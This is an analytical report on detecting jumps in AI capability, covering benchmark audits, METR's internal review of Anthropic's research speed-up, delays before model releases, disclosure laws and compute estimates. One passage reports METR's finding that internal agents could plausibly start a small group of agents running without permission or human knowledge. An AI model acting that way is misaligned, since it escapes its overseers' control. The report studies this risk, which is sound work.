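Independent testing does most to prevent false jumps. A tester who runs every model under the same conditions and publishes all the results removes the effects of selective reporting and mixed test conditions. Such testing is still uncommon. Of the 17 benchmarks in the comparison of open and closed models, only six had scores from one independent tester who ran every model in a comparable way. Four relied largely on scores that developers or others submitted, and the other seven had smaller problems.

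Independent testers can also keep their questions private, which should reduce the benefit of training on them. But they cannot test a model if its developer denies them access, and they cannot publish a precise score if their tasks are too easy. Using more and harder tasks helps only with the second problem.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, unclear questions and overlap with training data. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews to audit benchmarks and publish the results in one place. Removing wrong answers raises the ceiling and can reveal a jump they had hidden, while finding questions that leaked into training data can show that an apparent jump was false.

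Timing limits how much audits can help with early warning. In the study of 60 benchmarks, those with documented faults were 51 months old on average, compared with 31 months for the rest. Newer tests may be better made, but people have also had less time to find their faults. New tests that the best models have not yet mastered matter most for detecting a jump, and they are the least likely to have been audited.

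## What assessments from inside the companies show that public data do not

Better tests and audits cannot help with models that outsiders never receive. Assessing those models requires access inside a company, which METR had twice in 2026. In early spring it examined the best internal models of four companies. From August to October it studied the pace of research at Anthropic, and on 5 November it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's September chart had shown the industry's best score rising in a straight line for two years. These findings can both be right, because one company can speed up while the industry's best score keeps rising at the same rate.

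### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of how staff used AI. Anthropic also shared its forecasts of a future model's results and measurements from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

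Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so its independent analysis relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

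The most useful information METR obtained may have been the dates when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With these dates, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Using these dates also avoids the false acceleration that appears in public data when a company starts releasing models sooner after its staff get them.

### Between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace

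METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's in-house version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval allows for chance variation under METR's preferred method. Other defensible analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a range that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. A speed-up of 1.1 would have given Anthropic only about five extra weeks of progress in a year. The published scores therefore favour a large speed-up but do not rule out a very small one. METR's overall estimate of about two also depends on evidence that readers cannot see.

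Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much less computing power newer methods need for the same result), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence may be less decisive than it sounds, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

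When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could understate Anthropic's real progress. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without the underlying scores.

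METR used the internal models to help assess whether Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or part of an acceleration, which public scores had left unclear since April. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos with no change of pace before or after it. The internal models released to staff later in 2026 do not fit that pattern, because their capabilities continue to rise faster than the old trend. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

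A jump and a faster pace may both have occurred. The pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fitted the points quite well. Starting the faster pace ten weeks after staff received Mythos, to give them time to put it to use, raised the estimate to 1.69 times. dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently doubled the old one, but says the scores may be too noisy to tell.

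Forecasters need to distinguish an acceleration from a one-time jump, because only an acceleration would keep moving Anthropic further above its old trend. The redrawn graphs suggest that some of the 1.9 may come from a one-time jump.

Press coverage left out some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how far gains on them carry over to other work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which could hide further progress.

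### One company or the whole industry

Epoch AI's trend line follows the best public model from any company. One can check whether its tracker missed what METR found by analyzing Anthropic's models in the same public table as a separate series.

Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025, a rise of 12.9 points a year. METR used almost exactly this period as its baseline. The industry's record rose by 14.8 points a year over nearly the same period, up to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. The next table gives the pace from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Pro to each of four later dates. The first three rows use Epoch AI's September data, and the last uses the score of 174 that Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

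| Measured up to | Anthropic's best public model | Anthropic's pace, points a year | Ratio to its earlier pace | Industry's pace, points a year | Ratio to its earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 (155.0) | 22.8 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 (157.7) | 16.4 | 1.3 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 (162.5) | 22.4 | 1.7 | 18.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 (174) | 24.4 | 1.9 | 21.8 | 1.5 |

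Anthropic's speed-up is visible in public data by this rough method, and by November it is the same size as METR's. The close match is partly luck, because each figure depends on its first and last scores, and Epoch AI changed its fitting method before it scored Fable 5.2.

The industry's ratios are probably too high, because GPT-5 Pro was about two points below Epoch AI's trend line. If GPT-5 Pro had been on the line, the industry's ratio would have been 0.9 in June and 1.2 in November. Epoch AI's straight line therefore described the industry fairly well up to the summer. Anthropic started about three points behind OpenAI, so it could improve much faster than before for months without moving the industry's record far above its old path.

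*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short LessWrong posts dating from 2024, describes the same pattern. In a comment written after METR's report, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and that each company sped up only once. Whichever company was improving faster then came to dominate the record. On this account, it would be a mistake to multiply the two speed-ups and conclude that the frontier is moving four times as fast as in 2023.

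Anthropic's earlier progress was less even than this account implies. Its best public score rose by 7.5 points in the four months to February 2025, but by only 5.1 points in the next seven months. The speed-up looks much larger if the comparison starts in February 2025 than if it starts a year earlier.

In September, Epoch AI's tracker had no clear acceleration to report for the industry's frontier. For Anthropic, the relevant numbers were in the tracker's data but not in its headline, which counts as a miss under the definition used here. But a claim that Anthropic had sped up would have been hard to defend for most of the year. In February its pace appeared to have nearly doubled, and by May the ratio had fallen to 1.3. A single late or weak release affected METR's estimate less because METR had more models between the public releases.

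A company-by-company chart would be easy to add to the public record. It would also raise more false alarms, because each company releases only a few record-setting models a year and any of several companies could produce a lucky score.

### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic had described its own speed-up before METR did, but in weaker terms. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), published on 14 August, Anthropic stated in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

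METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said it seemed plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

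"Less than two" is accurate for a 1.97-fold speedup in progress, but it is equally accurate for a 1.2-fold one. A reader who took it to mean 1.2 would expect about two and a half extra months of progress in a year, while 1.97 implies almost twelve. The public report was therefore little help in telling a modest change from a doubling, even though its author had a much more precise figure.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this judgment sixteen weeks after that date.

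In an earlier dispute of the same kind, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusions. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. METR later estimated that such a speedup had been under way since the previous autumn.

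*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a separate threshold in Anthropic's policy for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, judged on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had written only that it "may imminently meet" it in a stock-market filing earlier that week. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

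### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It also thinks other causes probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. The cause matters for early warning because an acceleration driven by AI itself could reinforce itself, whereas one from a new training method may level off.

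nostalgebraist suspects the second. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is the usual explanation for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's later change was about the same size and had a similar shape, so it may be the same improvement arriving a year later. METR's reasons for preferring AI assistance are largely among the redactions, which leaves outsiders unable to test one explanation against the other.

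Cotra shows how much METR's explanation requires. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods, and AI assistance speeds up only the improvement in methods. If methods supplied half of the earlier growth, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. If they supplied two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of the amount of work, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.

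Cotra puts the speed-up of researchers' work today at perhaps ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. These figures are uncertain, but outsiders can look for evidence of such a speed-up in a company's records, where a tenfold increase in what its researchers achieve should be visible.

Records from OpenAI are mixed. LessWrong user Grendel1209 (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) reads the company's November data on its own research as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July, and the amount of code each person changed had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, there should be a clear effect at OpenAI too, since its models are not far behind.

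This evidence is weaker than it looks, because experiments need computing power, and in Cotra's calculation that supply does not grow any faster. Researchers with better help might run the same number of experiments but choose them more carefully. Still, the data show that research need not grow tenfold when AI use does.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a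 major factor in recent gains, so the October finding may already be out of date.

Google and OpenAI have also released data showing that their models handle much shorter tasks in everyday research than public benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with the companies' own figures. At an 80% success rate, the converted estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal work is messier than METR's tasks, and the conversion adds error, but that error alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Internal data can therefore lower estimates of AI's abilities as well as raise them.

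On 24 November METR published a second analysis, this time of data OpenAI had released on how well its models predict text. The analysis shows a sharp improvement around March 2026. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary causes largely explain it. In gw's account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, which would produce a jump. The post faults METR for leaving this explanation out.

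Before these disputes were settled, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's doubled pace with its 80% guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and estimated the speed-up due to AI at about 1.7 times. Within five days of METR's report, all of them had moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace the best human researchers to 2027. Such a large revision by people who follow the public trackers closely suggests that the trackers had not given them this information. The revision also relies heavily on a guess whose supporting evidence outsiders cannot check.

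### How long models stay out of sight

The delay between internal use and release has varied from weeks to many months. In an early case, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), and the company released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. During that time the public had only much weaker models. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scores 13 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. No public benchmark index could have registered the difference before the release.

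OpenAI disclosed a later model sooner but gave few details. On 19 July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and that it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which came out 19 days later, was a different model. An ECI reader that August would have seen an ordinary gain on the trend line and no entry for the experimental model, which was stronger at mathematics.

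METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its first study from inside the companies, assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start running without permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May, so the public got this independent evidence nine weeks after the period ended. Unlike the later study of Anthropic, the report left out very little that mattered to its conclusions.

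METR found that agents using the most advanced internal models could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the example of MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. The agents did much worse at strategic judgment and at anticipating an opponent. METR also concluded that they could plausibly start a small group of agents running without human knowledge, but not keep a large one hidden from an active investigation.

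By comparison, METR's public time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. Much of this difference comes from the tasks, since recreating a program suits AI unusually well, and public models could also attempt MirrorCode. The study still gave outsiders independent information about internal models, for which they otherwise had to rely on the companies.

The public can learn of an unreleased model through its published work, as happened with OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by such a model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had attempted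 about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was published on 26 October, eight days after the models found it, alongside OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

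This was clearly a remarkable ability, but a tracker would have struggled to record it. An open problem has no earlier scores for comparison, and nobody had published older models' results on the same 4,000 problems. One success in eleven could therefore represent three months of progress or two years. Mathematicians learned what the model could do, but not how far above trend it was. They also did not know when OpenAI's staff had first used it, so they could not calculate the delay before the public learned of it.

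| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | First public evidence | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | By July 2025 | 19 July 2025, company announcement | None planned for several months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, staff use | 7 April 2026, company announcement | None; a public version of its successor came on 9 June |
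| The model behind OpenAI's October papers | By early October 2026 | 6 October 2026, its results | Not released when the papers appeared |

These famous cases were chosen because somebody disclosed the dates, so they cannot show the typical delay. Companies rarely publish when staff received a model, and ordinary releases with short delays attract little attention.

### Whether competition keeps the gap short

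A company that holds back a finished model loses customers to rivals that don't. OpenAI had few serious competitors at the time of GPT-4, but by 2026 several companies were replacing their best models every few months. On this view, a company's internal models should stay ahead of its public ones only for as long as safety tests and launch preparations take, and public scores should rarely be far out of date.

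dprkay noticed that two internal models on METR's graph appear on the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. If those two cases are representative, much of the company's work reaches customers quickly.

Competition puts less pressure on a company to release a model when the company has a reason not to sell it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. A model may also be too expensive to run for millions of customers, or worth more as a research assistant than as a product. These reasons apply mostly to the strongest models, which an early-warning system most needs to measure.

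The same release delay hides a larger capability gap when progress is faster. At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month delay puts a company's internal models 3.5 points ahead of public ones. At 1.9 times that pace, the lead grows to 6.7 points, and the company would have to cut the delay to about seven weeks to keep it at 3.5. Similarly, if time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month delay gives insiders models with time horizons 1.8 times as long as those of public models. If they double every 1.8 months, the factor is 3.2.

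The same model can also achieve more inside a company than outside it, an advantage that release dates do not measure. A company can run thousands of copies on one problem and keep the best result. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, who estimates that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do, though that number is a rough guess.

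Brinsa adds that when a model helps to build its successor, any oversight has to happen before the model is disclosed, because by the time of release it may already have contributed to the next one.

### What disclosure laws require

Most AI disclosure rules take effect when a company offers a model to others. But California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

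The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, and it does not require companies to give benchmark scores or the date staff received a model. The more detailed public report on a new model is due only when the company deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A developer could therefore comply fully while using a much stronger model internally for months without telling the public how capable it was.

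SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". Use by a hundred researchers might qualify, or might not if the company considers them part of a test. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include dangerous loss of control and theft of a model's weights that leads to injury, so an unusually large gain in capability would not by itself require a report.

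The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the EU market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, exclude a model used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear how this applies to a model that writes code for the company's next commercial model. The company could call that internal research, but a regulator could reasonably call it essential to the product.

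The Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The notice can come before release, so it could be one of the earliest official signals. But it concerns only training compute, and every leading model now exceeds the threshold, so the Commission would not learn from it that a new model was five months ahead of trend. The duty also may not cover a model that the developer never intends to sell.

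New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The incident reports will help only if an incident occurs. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If the auditors examine internal models and can publish what they find, assessments like METR's visit to Anthropic could become regular. But an annual audit could still miss several generations of models, and METR's experience suggests that permission to publish would matter as much as access.

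## What compute records reveal and miss

Computing power is the one input to AI that outsiders can partly measure before a model exists. A large data centre takes up to two years to build, its owner has to apply for permits, and anyone can buy a satellite picture of the site. Records of chips and data centres can therefore show well in advance how large the next training runs could be. They are a much weaker guide to how capable the resulting models will be, because Epoch AI's central estimate is that more than half of recent progress came from better methods rather than more computing power.

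### Estimating training compute

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, it prefers to count the operations. For most language models the count is

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens once needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

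If the developer keeps those numbers secret, Epoch AI estimates the total by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice, typically 30% to 50%. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, its 2020 model, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, so at 30% of top speed the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

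As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using the compute of models with similar scores. These estimates are no help in detecting a jump, because a model that scored higher through better methods would get too high a compute estimate. Epoch AI warns analysts to leave them out of any study of how compute affects scores.

Epoch AI labels each compute estimate by the width of its 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and is labeled "Speculative", so its 90% range runs from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

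Few recent frontier models have a compute figure at all. Of the dozen or so models that set an ECI record between September 2024 and April 2026, Epoch AI's May 2026 table had compute figures for only two, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, and both figures were speculative. The table contains more than 20 models released in 2026, but only Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a figure. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly below GPT-5, which had been released almost six months earlier.

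*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Both of Epoch AI's main methods need those numbers.

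A complete list of training figures would still omit most research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research.

### Counting chips and data centres

Data centres are easier to measure than training runs. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment around a building indicates how much power the chips inside can use. Epoch AI identifies this equipment in satellite images and counts the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed almost exactly the same capacity.

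The next step is to convert power into a number of chips. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, draws 700 watts, or roughly 1,450 watts including its share of the servers and network. At that rate, 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 H100s. Epoch AI expresses the capacity of newer chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a much narrower margin than its best label for training compute allows. It has made larger errors, once calculating 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, unrealistic for the building's size, because it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. Some Amazon buildings have no cooling equipment that is obvious from above. Even with a perfect power estimate, outsiders may not know which AI company uses a site, since rental agreements are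 often secret.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Estimates of the world total therefore rely on chip sales. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the sales figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because companies often don't publish exact numbers.

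Sales data also arrive late. Nvidia has started shipping its new Rubin chips, but Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Epoch AI also assumes that chips come into use a quarter after they are sold. Satellite images and permits provide information much earlier, although construction plans change.

Outsiders have little to check these estimates against. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a similar model by the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, but the firm sells it to businesses rather than publishing it. FAS also points out that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

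### How much progress compute explains

The method behind the ECI gives a way to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k·log(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The number k determines how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods, including the training data. If two models use the same compute, the one with the higher b is more capable.

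To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that one developer trained the same way. Within such a family, b is constant, so capability plotted against log(F) should be a straight line with slope k. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the best models over time and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year.

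Overall capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. With compute held fixed, better methods would therefore have produced about 54% of that gain, leaving 46% for larger training runs. To produce the remaining 0.253 units, training compute would have had to grow by a factor of e^(0.253/0.168), or 4.5, each year. This is fairly close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6.

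A rise of 0.297 in b has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Because methods improved, developers each year needed only about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach a given capability.

That figure is very uncertain because k differs between the families.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain with compute held fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
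|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 units | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 units | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 units | 20 times (7 to 50) |

A lower k means extra compute helps less, so better methods have to account for more of the progress. Across the three families, the compute needed for a given capability could have fallen by a factor of 1 to 50 a year. The yearly gain from methods ranges from about 0.1 to 0.5 units, which would leave compute responsible for up to 80% of progress at the low end and as little as 10% at the high end. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

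The formula also assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. If some methods help only at large scale, k changes over time and the split between compute and methods is less clear. Calculating b also requires a compute figure, and Epoch AI's table has none for record-setting models such as o1 and o3, so the result may understate what reasoning models contributed.

The 54% is what methods contribute once somebody has discovered them. Companies also need compute to discover them, and those experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute. A record of all research compute would probably explain more of the progress than a record of final training runs, but outsiders have much less data on it.

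Using the central value of k, one can convert an error in a compute estimate into months of progress.

| Epoch AI's label | Range in either direction | Same range in growth of training compute, at 5 times a year | Same range in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| Likely | 10 times | 17 months | 8 months |
| Speculative | 31 times | 26 months | 13 months |

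A speculative estimate would thus be too rough to reveal a jump of five months, even if compute were the only thing that mattered.

### Larger runs, reasoning models and DeepSeek R1

On the ECI scale, k is about 4 points, so doubling training compute should add about 2.8 points and a tenfold increase about 9. The table applies this to four pairs of models, using Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, and shows where a forecast from compute alone succeeds and where it fails.

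| Comparison | Change in training compute | ECI change expected from compute alone | Actual ECI change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 18 times as much | +11.6 | +11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) to DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 6% more | +0.2 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) to DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 1/109 as much | −18.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 1/6 as much | −7.0 | +12.3 |

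Someone who knew the size of GPT-4.5's training run in advance could have predicted its lead over GPT-4 almost perfectly. The match is partly luck, since both compute figures could be wrong by a factor of 10, and two years of better methods should also have contributed to the lead. But they would have been right to expect a much better model from a much larger run. They could not have predicted from the size of that run that o1 would pass GPT-4.5's score two months before GPT-4.5 came out.

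DeepSeek R1 is the clearest case of compute records missing a capability jump. Lack of disclosure cannot explain it, because Epoch AI labels R1's compute figure "Confident". DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 to reason, which used hardly any extra compute but raised the model's score by about six months' worth of progress at the recent pace. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly, so the gain could have been smaller, but even half of it would be many times what we would expect from the added compute.

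Epoch AI's database would not have flagged R1 either, because its "frontier" label is based on training compute and at least ten earlier models had used more. Yet R1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5, which came out five weeks later and used about a hundred times as much compute.

Compute records gave little warning of reasoning models in general. The entries for o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 are still blank, and part of these models' advantage comes from computing they do while answering, which a training figure does not include. Growth in new capacity slowed at about the time capabilities sped up. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These trends don't contradict each other, because chips sold in 2023 may have trained models in 2024, but nobody could have predicted the speed-up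 from the chip data.

GPT-5 broke a pattern that forecasters had relied on. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably spent more on developing it once experiments are included. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up the later stages of training.

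### Research compute at Anthropic

METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI itself, a cause that records of training compute cannot show. Another possible cause is growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that such growth accounts for a large part of the speed-up. In the model he uses, progress in methods is proportional to

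(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. If AI quadruples the labour and compute stays the same, progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress is four times as fast. Ideas are worth more when there are chips to test them on, so Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand both together. He calculates that AI's own share of the acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

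The argument depends on an incentive and on whether Anthropic's research compute really began to grow faster. It also depends on what counts as a contribution from AI. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could also credit AI with the result of that purchase. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a regulator considering limits on research compute, because it indicates how much such limits could slow progress.

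Company-level compute records could help settle this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The estimates start from OpenAI's own reports of its power use and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, assume that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia sold that year. They cover everything OpenAI runs, including its service for about a billion users, so an analyst would also need to know how much of the total went to research and how that share had changed.

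### How far ahead the records reach

Computing capacity is still growing quickly by every measure.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| New AI capacity added each quarter, worldwide | Since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Total AI capacity, worldwide | Since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| Largest single data centre, by computing power | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| Largest single data centre, by electrical power | Since mid-2024 | 2.3 times |
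| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 times |

The total had reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the time of Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

Training compute has grown faster than the largest data centre partly because companies have trained for longer. Epoch AI found that training times grew by about 1.5 times a year. Multiplying that by the largest data centre's yearly growth of 3.3 times gives almost exactly the yearly growth in training compute, 5 times. Companies can't lengthen their runs indefinitely when rivals release new models every few months. If training times stopped growing and nothing else changed, capability would rise about 13% more slowly by the formula above.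 Compute records could reveal such a slowdown early.

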